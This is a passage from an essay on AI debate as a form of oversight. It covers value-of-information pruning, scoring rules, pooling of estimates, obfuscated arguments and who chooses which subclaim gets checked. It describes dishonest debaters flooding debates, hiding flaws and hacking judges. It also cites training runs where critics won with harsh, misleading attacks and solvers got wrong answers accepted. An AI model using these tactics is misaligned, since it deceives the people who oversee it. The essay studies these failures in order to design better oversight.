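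If the judge caps penalties by scaling them all down by the same factor, the incentive to be accurate weakens but remains. Cutting off only the largest penalties can remove that incentive. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a debater who has already reached the cutoff receives no extra penalty for lowering its stated probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and such low estimates are the most likely to hide a catastrophe.

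### When the audit can be wrong

An audit of the compound could be a laboratory study, but in most debates it would be another round of argument, decided by the same judge. The score then rewards the debater for predicting the judge's decision, which may differ from the truth. If the judge is right nine times in ten and the true probability of toxicity is 0.2, the judge will call the compound toxic with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so a debater maximising its score should state 0.26 rather than 0.2.

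The judge can correct for a known error rate. In this example, the judge can count a finding of "toxic" as 1.125 and a finding of "safe" as −0.125. These numbers average 1 for toxic compounds and 0 for safe ones, so under the quadratic rule the debater again does best by stating 0.2.

The correction fails if the debater can influence the judge's errors. Suppose it can persuade the judge to declare nine in ten toxic compounds safe, while the judge still clears every safe one. The probability of a "toxic" finding is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the debater gets its best expected score by stating that number, the same false estimate that got the subclaim pruned. More frequent audits or larger penalties would strengthen that incentive.

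This could happen in practice. *Research update*, a July 2026 report on training AI systems through debate games, found that training made proposals more accurate but also produced judge hacking, in which debaters exploit the judge's weaknesses. Audits are therefore most useful for subclaims that someone can settle by measurement, such as whether a compound damages a rat's liver, and are no use against a false value weight, because no measurement can expose it.

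## When the debaters give different estimates

If one debater understates the probability of toxicity as 0.02, the opponent can object and say it is 0.2. The judge still has to decide whether to spend 2 points on a check, so the pruning rule must turn the two estimates into one decision. Some ways of combining them keep the crux from being pruned, but others still let the lying debater win.

### Averaging the numbers

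The plain average works surprisingly well, because no estimate the opponent gives can get this crux pruned. If the honest estimate is 0.2, an opponent who says 0 lowers the average to 0.1, the decision threshold, where the check is worth the most, 9 points. An opponent who says 1 raises the average to 0.6, where the check is still worth 4 points.

As the probability increases, the value of a perfect check rises in a straight line to a single peak, then falls in a straight line. Averaging the honest probability with any other therefore cuts the value by at most half. If a check is worth more than 4 points at the honest probability, no false estimate can get it pruned. If it is worth between 2 and 4, a false estimate can, but the city then loses at most 2 points net, provided the false estimate does not also decide the verdict.

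Forecasters often average log-odds instead. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as the ordinary average of the logarithms of the experts' odds, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. This gives extreme probabilities much more influence.

| Opponent's number (honest estimate 0.2) | Plain average | Value of check | Log-odds average | Value of check |
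|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 0.067 | 6.0 |
| 0.002 | 0.101 | 9.0 | 0.022 | 1.97 |
| 0.0001 | 0.100 | 9.0 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.595 | 4.1 | 0.833 | 1.7 |

When nobody objected, a liar could get the check dropped by reporting 0.02. Now the liar has to report about 0.002, which is only slightly harder. If the liar reports 0.0001, the honest debater can save the check only by exaggerating too, to about 0.84. If either debater reports zero, the combined probability is zero, whatever the other reports. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and notes that plain averaging does not have it.

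Neither average is correct in general. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which rule gives the right probability under different assumptions about where the reports come from. Plain averaging is right when the reports describe alternative cases and only one case applies, as when a question about "Cambridge" could mean the English city or the American one. Averaging log-odds is right when, for example, both sources draw on independent evidence but report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Multiplying the odds is right when the sources have independent evidence, report it accurately and start from even odds.

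Tammet and colleagues also prove that all three rules lead to the same decision when the threshold is one half. The city's threshold is 0.1, so the choice of rule matters. With estimates of 0.2 and 0.02, the plain average favours rejection and the log-odds average favours approval. Multiplying the odds gives about 0.005, which also gets the check pruned.

If a judge thinks the two debaters are equally likely to be the honest one, and that the honest debater's estimate is accurate, the judge is in the "Cambridge" situation. The plain average is then the right estimate, unless the numbers themselves are evidence of who is lying. For example, an unsupported estimate of 0.0001 should probably count against the debater who gave it.

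No formula can fully make up for having only two sources when one of them lies. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies how to combine "high" or "low" reports from a group that includes some liars. If the *k* liars are a small enough share of the group, one of the best methods is to drop the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and average the rest. With two debaters and one liar, that leaves nothing to average. When the share of liars is too large, the best method ignores the reports.

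The judge can limit the liar's influence by making an independent estimate and using the middle of the three numbers. If the judge puts the probability at 0.05 and the debaters say 0.2 and 0.0001, the middle number is 0.05, and the check is worth 4.5. The liar can't push the middle number outside the range between the honest estimate and the judge's. This only works if the judge's estimate is reasonable. If it were 0.01, the liar could still get the check dropped.

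### Pruning only when both debaters agree

The judge could also calculate the value of the check separately from each debater's estimate and prune only if both values are below the checking cost. An honest debater who estimates 0.2 can then prevent the pruning, because that estimate gives a value of 8 whatever the opponent says.

The rule fails when both debaters are confident and disagree. Suppose one says 0.01 and the other says 0.9. The check is worth 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 under the first estimate and 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 under the second, so the rule drops it. But the first debater recommends approval and the second recommends rejection. If 0.9 is right, approving the compound averages −80. A judge who gave the two estimates equal weight would estimate 0.455, and at that probability the check is worth about 5.5.

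As with the two groups of residents who disagreed about value weights, each debater's figure assumes that the city will follow that debater's advice. Here a liar can exploit that assumption. A debater who would lose a check nine times in ten can state a figure of 0.01, agree with the other side to drop the subclaim, and hope to persuade a judge who has seen no evidence about toxicity.

The judge can fix this by using the highest value the check would have at any probability between the two estimates, since a judge who does not know how far to trust each debater could reasonably settle anywhere in that range. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.9 lie on either side of the threshold of 0.1, where the value peaks at 9, so the judge keeps the check. If both estimates are on the same side of the threshold, the highest value is at whichever is closer to it. With two options and a checking cost below 9, the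 judge therefore prunes the check only if both debaters find its value low and favour the same default decision.

Under the repaired rule, a liar cannot get a check dropped if the honest debater's estimate alone would be enough to keep it. The honest estimate is always one end of the range, so the highest value of information in the range is at least the value at that estimate. The plain average and the log-odds average also always fall within the range, so the rule keeps every check that would be kept using either average.

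If the debaters also disagree about other inputs, such as the loss from approving a toxic compound, the judge has to search every combination within the stated ranges, as with the residents' weights.

### Flooding the debate with side questions

Under the repaired rule, a dishonest debater can no longer use a false number to lower the value of a check, but can still use one to raise it. Suppose a debater who wants rejection accepts that the probability of toxicity is 0.2, then raises 28 side questions, such as which of two delivery contracts would suit the city. Each is actually worth 0.1 points, but the debater supplies inputs that make each appear to be worth 9, so the rule keeps them all.

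If the city can make only five checks and starts with the subclaims that have the highest values, it never checks toxicity, which has a value of only 8. If it picks five of the 29 subclaims at random, it checks toxicity 17% of the time. If toxicity goes unchecked, the city rejects the compound by default, and the liar gets the same result as if the rule had pruned the crux.

Averaging the two debaters' values would not help, because the average of 0.1 and 9 is 4.55, still well above 2. The judge does not know who is lying, so a rule that lets an honest debater save a useful subclaim also lets a dishonest debater save a useless one. Erring toward keeping subclaims is still worthwhile if dishonest debaters don't exploit it too often, because losing the toxicity check leaves the city a net 6 points worse off, as much as three wasted checks.

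A losing debater has a strong motive to change the subject. Barnes and colleagues noticed that under their rules, a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better chance. The last round decides the whole debate, so a losing debater can do better by arguing about a delivery contract than about toxicity.

### Loops and recursion payments

Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem, which they called looping. If a random draw decides which debater picks the next subclaim, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time it wins the draw, so the debate may never reach a claim the judge can settle. If each return undoes all progress and the honest debater needs four picks in a row to reach such a claim, the debate takes 30 rounds on average. If it needs 20 picks in a row, one for each halving in the prime-counting example, the average is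 about 2 million rounds.

Their solution, published in 2020, was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next, so a debater who keeps looping keeps losing points. After each round, both say whether they are willing to give up the points. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses the next subclaim. If both are, one is picked at random to choose.

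The payments also work well against flooding when the honest debater knows which subclaim matters. In the city's case, a debater arguing for approval loses by default but has an 80% chance of winning if the city checks toxicity, so it is willing to pay up to 0.8 of a win. If both debaters offer to pay in each of five rounds, the honest one has a 97% chance of choosing at least once. Flooding then gains the liar only about 0.025 of a win on average, so a payment of 0.03 of a win per choice is enough to make it unprofitable.

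However, an honest debater who is unsure may not be willing to give up what a check requires. Suppose the honest probability of toxicity is 0.05, so the city approves the compound by default. A debater who warns against the compound would win only one check in 20, so it would give up at most 0.05 of a win for a check, even though the check is worth 4.5 points to the city. It would still request the check if that meant giving up 0.03 of a win, but not 0.1.

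A flat payment discourages honest warnings about rare disasters more than it discourages anything else, because almost any payment is too high for them. Suppose the earlier compound, which would lose the city 100,000 points if toxic, has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being toxic. Since the city approves by default, the check is worth 5 points. But the debater who asks for it expects to win only once in 20,000 debates, so it would give up no more than 0.00005 of a win to request the check.

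The judge could fix this by tying the reward to the stakes. A debater who asks for a check would lose 2 points, the cost of the check, and receive whatever the check saves the city. In this case the debater would receive 100,000 points once in 20,000 debates, or 5 on average, and would ask for the check. A debater raising a side question worth 0.1 would lose 1.9 on average. The average net reward matches the value of the information minus the cost of the check, which is what the city cares about. But the value weights have to come from outside the debate, and such large, rare rewards would make training as noisy as the large penalties needed to enforce a scoring rule would. The reward also has to outweigh whatever a liar gains by wasting the city's checks.

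### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

All these remedies assume that the honest debater can tell the judge which subclaim to keep. A dishonest debater can often prevent this by using the kind of very long argument mentioned earlier, where neither side can find the few flawed steps. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography, and the question of whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, citing a test that can show a number has factors without finding them, and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it does not, then picks a number *X* and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*.

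At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number. The honest debater has to guess, and the dishonest one then splits the chosen range again. After many splits, the range is so small that it almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater is defending a true statement.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than following the proof, so failing to find a mistake in the factoring argument means less than failing to find one in the proof. But they found they could build similar arguments, without such an obvious difference in difficulty, for all the physics questions they were studying.

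The prime-counting debate also fails if the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate the rest. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a liar overstates the total and spreads the error evenly over the two halves, then does the same each time a range is split again. The honest debater knows the total is too high but can only guess which half to challenge. If the full range contains 1,024 short ranges and the liar's counts for eight of them are wrong, picking a half at random ten times leads to a wrong count less than 1% of the time.

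Value of information does not help the honest debater here. Suppose the other debater gives a 1,024-step argument that the compound is safe, and the honest debater thinks there is a 5% chance that it is toxic. If it is toxic, exactly one step is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one. The city approves by default, so checking one step is worth 0.05 ÷ 1,024 × 90, or about 0.004 points. The rule drops every step, even though both debaters could agree on all these numbers. Checking the whole argument is worth 4.5 points but uses up 2,048.

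A liar can build such an argument by the method Barnes and Christiano suggest, which is to pick a subclaim that is probably true if the conclusion is true and about 50% likely otherwise, argue that it supports the conclusion, and repeat. In a version using formal logic, each split doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one false, so ten splits give 1,024 claims with one false.

The honest debater can at least say that the steps are connected. Suppose an argument relies on two claims that each have a 50% chance of being true but cannot both be true. A judge who treats the claims as independent will give the argument a 25% chance of being right, although it must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters give each probability assuming the earlier answers were correct. The honest debater could then say that the first claim is 50% likely, and that the second is certainly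 false if the first is true. The judge would know that something is wrong, but not which claim to check.

The judge cannot take a debater's word that an argument has a hidden flaw, because a liar can say the same about any long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The largest disagreement at the bottom of these arguments was between estimates of roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Later protocols try to deal with obfuscation by limiting the kinds of argument debaters may use.

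In the city's case, as with the ten routes to toxicity, a single study that settles the whole question avoids the problem. The study is worth 4.5 points and running it uses up 2, so the judge can run it and ignore the 1,024 steps.

Some questions have no such test, or the judge may be unable to weigh the alternative. While playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Beth Barnes was convinced the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. A dishonest argument using Bernoulli's principle gave a different answer, and Barnes was fairly sure it was wrong but could not find the flaw. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on the judge finding the perpetual motion argument more convincing, because debate is supposed to spare the judge from comparing two large arguments.

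### Debating the estimate itself

The debaters could treat the probability as another subclaim and debate it first. Suppose the judge thinks 0.2 and 0.0001 are equally likely to be right. If the city checks toxicity immediately, it gets 7 points on average after subtracting 2 for the check. If it first learned which number was right, it would approve without a check at 0.0001, for about 10 points, or run the check at 0.2, for 6 points after the same subtraction. The average is about 8, so debating the estimate first is worthwhile only if it uses up less than 1 point, half as much as the check.

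The cautious rule limits how much debate about whether to debate the judge should allow. Under this rule, the city will run the check unless someone persuades it not to, so settling the estimate can save at most the 2 points the check would use. A further debate about whether to debate the estimate can save at most the points that debating the estimate would use. If every debate uses 2 points, none of them is worth having. Under a rule that prunes whenever the debaters disagree, however, debating the estimate could lead the city to run a check worth 6 points net.

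Even a single debate about the estimate may not end by itself. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay, considers a dishonest debater whose arguments never reach anything the judge can settle. In an example from the discussion below the essay, one debater shows that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking it into simpler sums. The second, dishonest debater says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the simpler sums is wrong, the dishonest debater claims not to know and says the mistake may be deep in the opponent's argument. If the debate follows the false argument instead, the dishonest debater can keep producing similar steps. When the debate stops at an arbitrary point, whoever spoke last may win.

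The essay proposes that a debater gain 1 point for a successful objection and lose 2 points when the opponent defeats their argument. A liar would then do better to concede than to raise an objection that the opponent will probably defeat. After the discussion, the author admitted that there was little reason to prefer this scoring.

A depth limit is more promising. One participant in the discussion argues that an answer whose supporting argument can be completed within the limit will beat one without such an argument. The limit guarantees that the debate ends, but it favours the honest debater only if the truth has a supporting argument that is short enough and that the judge can follow.

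A debater might be able to support an estimate of 0.2 with past cases. If 40 of 200 similar compounds turned out to be toxic, the judge can inspect the records, and the opponent can dispute whether the compounds are similar. There are too few past cases to support an estimate of 1 in 5,000, so the debaters would have to argue about chemistry, where a liar can more easily hide a mistake.

The debaters could also argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. When a reader suggested this to Barnes and Christiano, the reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to say why. A judge without that experience can't test the feeling, and a dishonest debater can claim to have it too.

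## Who should choose the subclaim: debaters or judge

After a debate has pruned some subclaims, someone must choose which of the remaining ones to examine next. If the debaters choose, a dishonest one can protect a decisive fact without misstating any number, by using the city's checks on other things, while an honest one can have the weak point checked first. The judge doesn't know which debater is honest, and usually knows less than either about where the weak points are.

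### Steering in the 2019 debates

In experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters evade questions and often gain control of where the discussion went. Two people who understood a tricky physics problem took opposite sides, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who found it confusing. In the early debates they could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or call it too vague to answer. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and posing a question of their own. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

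The researchers then wrote stricter rules. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and objects to parts of the other's argument. The other debater concedes or challenges each objection. The debate recurses on one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate. The researchers had not settled how to choose that objection, so "in order to be conservative" they let the malicious debater choose. If the honest debater wins even then, they should also win under any other method of choosing.

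The honest debater has a better chance in this test than it seems, because the liar can pick only from objections that someone has challenged. An honest debater who concedes every valid objection and challenges only invalid ones is right in every remaining dispute. Because the last round decides the outcome, a liar who moves the debate to a side issue still has to win on that issue.

The city's decision removes that second protection. The judge weighs price, taste and toxicity together, so a debater who wants rejection can choose the dispute about price, lose it, and still get the compound rejected because nobody examined toxicity. The city gets −2 points, instead of the 6 it would have averaged by checking toxicity.

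Picking the right subclaim is also not enough if a debater can change its meaning afterwards. One dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the water spills over only if it means the ice plus the air. The debater could wait to see which step the opponent attacked and then choose the meaning that made that step true. Someone defending the compound could do the same with "safe at normal doses", which might refer to the doses in a laboratory study or the doses people get from tap water.

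Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. Before attacking either half, a debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy has to settle on a meaning without knowing which half the debater will attack. Human debaters can only approximate this because it requires copying the opponent, which is easy with an AI system.

The problem was harder when the dishonest debater broke it down misleadingly, so that every claim was true but the conclusion was still wrong. No choice among those claims would have exposed the error. The researchers therefore had both debaters present their own arguments at the same time. In the city's debate, this would mean that the subclaim to check could come from either debater's list.

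### One speaker and one check

Economists have studied who should choose what to check in a simpler setting, with one speaker instead of two. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of a job applicant who describes two previous jobs. The new employer has time to call only one of the previous employers. Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is a number from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The applicant wants to be hired whatever the numbers are.

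If the employer ignores what the worker says, calls the first previous employer and hires on a score of at least 1/2, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. Letting the worker name a job, calling that employer and hiring on a score of at least 2/3 lowers the error rate to one in six. The threshold has to be higher because the worker will name the job with the higher score.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. Their proof considers three workers, only one of whom deserves the job. One of the undeserving workers has the same first score as the deserving worker, and the other has the same second score. If the deserving worker reports both scores truthfully and the employer rejects the claim, the employer makes a mistake. If the employer checks the first score and hires, the undeserving worker with that score could have made the same claim and been hired. If it checks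 the second score and hires, the other undeserving worker could have done the same. The chances of a mistake about the three workers therefore add up to at least 1. Sorting the possible workers into such trios shows that the overall error rate is at least one in six.

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) let the speaker choose the evidence. The worker now brings one reference, and the employer cannot ask for the other. The best rule is still to hire if the score is at least 2/3, and the error rate is still one in six. The results match because the employer's best rule in the first version was always to call whoever the worker named, so the worker chose the evidence in both versions.

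The listener benefits from choosing what to check only if the choice is unpredictable. In another example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a lawyer wants a suspect released because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness could have told any of ten stories, all equally likely. If the lawyer chooses which witness to present, the judge's best rule is wrong 9% of the time. If the lawyer has to report what both witnesses said, and the judge then investigates one at random, the error rate falls to 5%. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to lie about one of them to claim a contradiction, and the judge catches the lie half the time.

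A random check is unnecessary in cases like the worker's. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this for evenly distributed scores when a higher score never counts against the speaker and any blend of two unacceptable cases is itself unacceptable. But when the question is whether one piece of evidence contradicts another, the judge should be the one to choose the subclaim, and should choose it at random.

The same approach helps with the compound that comes in a hard-water form and a soft-water form. Learning only the form or only the type of water was worth nothing, but learning both was worth 5 points. Suppose a debater who wants approval knows both facts and has to state them before the judge checks one at random. If the form matches the water, the debater tells the truth and the city approves. If it doesn't, the debater has to lie about one fact, and the check exposes the lie half the time. The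 city gains an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points, so one check is now worth more than the 2 points it uses. Under a pruning rule that didn't account for the debater's statements, the same check would be worth zero.

### Letting the speaker set the odds

A listener can sometimes learn everything from a single test. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) describes a firm that is hiring a programmer and can test either maths or coding. The candidate knows their own level in each skill, a number from 0 to 1, and wants the total to look as high as possible.

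Suppose the candidate has 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding, a total of 0.8. If the firm chooses the test in advance, it learns nothing about the other skill. If the candidate chooses, they take the maths test, and the firm learns only that their coding score is below 0.6. Its best guess for the total is then 0.9, which is 0.1 too high.

The firm does better by asking what share of the total comes from maths. The honest answer is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The firm then gives the maths test with 75% probability and the coding test with 25%. It divides the score it sees by the probability of that test, so 0.6/0.75 in maths and 0.2/0.25 in coding both give the total of 0.8. Since the firm also knows the share from maths, either test reveals both skills.

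The candidate cannot gain by lying about the share. If they say 50%, the maths test suggests a total of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the coding test suggests 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The two tests are equally likely, so the average is still 0.8. For skills *x* and *y* and any stated share *p*, the average impression is:

*p* × (*x*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × (*y*/(1 − *p*)) = *x* + *y*

Lying replaces a certain result with a gamble that has the same average, so a risk-averse candidate does better by telling the truth. The firm needs no prior estimate of the candidate's skills, so the method would suit a judge who knows very little about the subject.

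With more subclaims, the judge can test each one with probability proportional to the points the debater says it contributes. Suppose a debater claims three benefits worth 6, 3 and 1 points, and the last is really worth nothing. The judge tests that one one time in ten, and gives the debater no credit for anything if the test exposes a false claim. The debater therefore gets 10 points nine times in ten, an average of 9, which is what an honest debater would have earned. If a pruning rule excluded the 1-point benefit as too small to check, the debater could keep the false point every time.

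Whether such a scheme can work depends on how the speaker's reward combines the subclaims. Carroll and Egorov prove that the listener can learn everything if the reward is submodular, which means that one strength adds no more to the reward when the speaker's other strengths are high than when they are low. A reward that adds up the strengths meets this condition. So does the reward from a contract that needs only one reliable supplier, because a second reliable supplier adds nothing. In the supplier example, the judge can check whichever supplier the debater calls the better one.

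Full learning is impossible if the reward is strictly supermodular, meaning that one strength adds more when the others are high. Suppose the city will approve the compound only if it harms neither the liver nor the kidneys. Evidence that the liver is safe then wins the debater nothing unless the kidneys are safe too. A debater whose compound damages only one of the organs will claim that both are safe unless the judge is certain to test the damaged one. Since the judge can run only one test, it cannot deter both a debater hiding liver damage and a debater hiding kidney damage.

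Safety claims usually have this second form, because one serious harm is enough to make a compound unsafe. Any main claim that is true only if every subclaim is true also has this form. If one of ten possible routes to harm is checked at random, a debater hiding a single flaw escapes detection nine times in ten.

### What people did with the choice

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested both arrangements with 192 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one of the cards and then accepted or rejected the hand. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted, and receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. The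 receiver chose which card to see in half the sessions, and the sender chose in the other half.

In theory, the receiver can do equally well whether the sender or the receiver chooses the card. The best outcome is to accept exactly the hands that contain a card of 7 or more, which is the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or about 81%. In practice, receivers averaged 0.782 points a round when they chose the card and 0.767 when senders did, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.641). Each rule was tested with eight separate groups of players, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for either.

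Senders lied often under both rules, reporting fewer than one in five bad hands truthfully. When they chose the card, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers chose less consistently, checking the higher of the two claims only 65% of the time. Receivers who responded optimally to the senders' actual behaviour would have earned 0.853 points when they chose the card and 0.827 when senders did. The right to choose could therefore have helped receivers slightly, but they did not use it well enough to benefit.

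The rule mattered much more to particular senders than to the average. These are the shares of hands that receivers accepted:

| Sender's hand | Sender chose the card | Receiver chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with a card of 7 or more | 87% | 88% |
| Good, without one | 43% | 69% |
| Bad, with a card of 7 or more | 68% | 44% |
| Bad, without one | 14% | 23% |

Senders with a bad hand and one strong card gained from choosing which card to show, because they could show the strong one and exaggerate the other. Senders without a strong card did better when the receiver chose, whether their hands were good or bad. Receivers who checked a low card and found it matched the claim usually accepted.

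The experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally, whereas for the city, approving a toxic compound is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Receivers accepted about 28.5% of all bad hands under each rule, so a heavier penalty for wrong acceptances would not have made one rule better than the other if everyone had played the same way. But a judge may care which bad hands are accepted. A debater with an excellent liver study and a kidney problem is like the sender with one strong card, who gains most from choosing the evidence.

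### What an opponent adds

A debate has a second speaker, who can change the result. Suppose a third player in the card game also sees both cards and wants the receiver to reject. The sender states both cards, the third player picks one, and the receiver looks at it. The receiver accepts if the stated cards add up to at least 11 and the card they looked at matches what the sender said.

A sender with a good hand tells the truth, so whichever card the opponent picks will match. A sender with a bad hand has to lie about at least one card to reach 11, and the opponent picks that card. The receiver is now right every time, compared with 81% at best before, and still sees only one card. If the receiver picked at random instead, a sender who lied about one card would go undetected half the time. The opponent is biased but chooses better because it knows which card the sender lied about.

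This also avoids the impossibility result for safety claims. If a debater claims that all ten routes to harm are closed when one is open, an opponent who knows which one can send the judge straight to it.

The speaker who did not make the claims has to choose which one to check, since a liar would choose a card they had described truthfully. The 2019 rules partly prevent this even when the malicious debater chooses. If an honest opponent objects only to the false claim, the liar can't choose a true one because no one has disputed it.

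The card game makes the opponent's job easy, though, because the opponent knows both cards and looking at one settles what it is. An honest debater facing a long argument with a hidden flaw may not know which step to pick. If the lie is a false value weight, the opponent can't point to anything that would settle the matter when revealed. In the card game, a single lie also shows that the hand is bad, whereas a debater caught exaggerating a benefit by one point may still be recommending the right decision.

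The opponent also has to want the check, which depends on the default decision.

### The case for and against the judge

A judge has no stake in the verdict, so it has no motive to keep toxicity out of the debate. It can also check unpredictably, which makes the listener's control valuable in Glazer and Rubinstein's two-witness example.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a further argument for letting the judge ask the questions. It sets out conditions under which a person with a limited budget can decide whether to accept a language model's claim by questioning the model and checking details of its answers. The protection against false claims does not assume that the model is honest. But more checks also make the person more likely to reject a true claim. Suppose a true claim passes each check 95% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, independently. Then 77%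 of true claims and 3% of false ones pass all of five checks, but only 60% of true claims pass all of ten. The paper leaves open how reliably human reviewers would carry out such checks.

The main argument against letting the judge choose is that the judge may not know which subclaim is the crux. Suppose the city can make only one check, and the honest debater knows that toxicity is the crux. If a coin toss decides which debater picks, the debate reaches toxicity half the time, and the city averages 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2 points. If the judge picks and finds toxicity with probability *q*, the city averages 8*q* − 2. The judge therefore does better than the coin toss only by finding toxicity more than half the time. A judge picking at random from toxicity and 28 side questions would find it about 3% of the time.

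The city could instead run two checks and let each debater pick one. The honest debater picks toxicity, the liar wastes the other check, and the city averages 8 − 4 = 4 points. A judge choosing a single check would have to find the crux 75% of the time to match this. Giving each debater one pick also limits flooding, since a liar can waste only one check however many side questions it raises.

This arrangement is wasteful in debates that have no crux, because the liar still uses up 2 points while the honest debater stays silent. It is better than making no checks only if more than a third of debates contain a crux like toxicity. The recursion payments described earlier could reduce the waste. A less wasteful compromise is to let each debater nominate one subclaim and have the judge choose between the two, which is much easier than searching a list of 29.

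Debaters can influence which subclaim the judge chooses, even when the final choice is the judge's. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) models a buyer who can inspect one feature of a product before deciding whether to buy it. The seller can gain by telling the buyer which features are best, even though the seller can say anything and the buyer is free to ignore it.

For example, suppose a product has three features, each with an independent 50% chance of being good. A good feature is worth 1 point to the buyer, and the price is 4/3 points. Without advice, the buyer inspects any one feature and buys if it is good, which happens half the time. If the seller names the best feature and the buyer inspects that one, the buyer buys unless all three are bad, so the chance of a sale rises to 7/8. The buyer gains 1/3 of a point on average either way, so only the seller benefits from the advice,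 even though the buyer controls the inspection. A rational buyer does no worse than by ignoring the seller, but a judge who is easily impressed could do worse.

Training experiments suggest that AI debaters will learn to impress the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve maths problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the solver learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

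The critic chose which part of a solution to attack, so the result gives some support for leaving that choice to a debater. But in early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they sometimes prevented the critic from explaining a point properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

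In the July 2026 training experiments mentioned earlier, the critic instead learned to attack solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were wrong. When it had two turns, it would agree with the solution in the first and declare it incorrect in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, even though the solver's answers kept improving.

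These judges only gave verdicts. If a judge also chose the subclaim, debaters could manipulate that choice too, and it would be harder to audit. Researchers can tell that a judge wrongly rejected a maths solution by comparing the verdict with the correct answer, but if a judge chooses to examine price, nothing in the debate shows that toxicity would have mattered more.

*When does debate help a weak judge* found that debate improved on a single adviser only when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. A judge below that level would probably choose subclaims badly too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage under discussion. This suggests that some of the gain came from debaters finding evidence, not from the judge checking answers better. A critic could also make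 the checking easier, for instance by naming an input that makes a program fail. Having the debater find the weak point and the judge check it uses their abilities better than having the judge search for it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare letting debaters choose the subclaim with letting the judge choose it, while keeping the rest of an AI debate the same. None appears to prune an AI debate by value of information either. The closest studies each include only part of this design.

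In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question either of two AI debaters over three rounds. Judges could also question the single adviser in the comparison group, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of letting the judge direct the discussion.

Two systems for analysing scientific papers let a moderator choose which points to pursue. In *Tree-of-Debate* (2025), language models argue for the merits of rival papers, and a moderator picks the subtopics and decides whether each needs another round. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a sceptic proposes a limitation of a paper, an advocate replies, and the sceptic revises or withdraws the point. A moderator then pursues it if it meets at least two of three conditions: it suggests a deeper problem, the evidence supports a narrower claim, or another step would produce something new. The system goes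 only one level deeper, because going further revealed few additional limitations and made the results much less precise. None of the conditions depends on whether the answer would change a decision.

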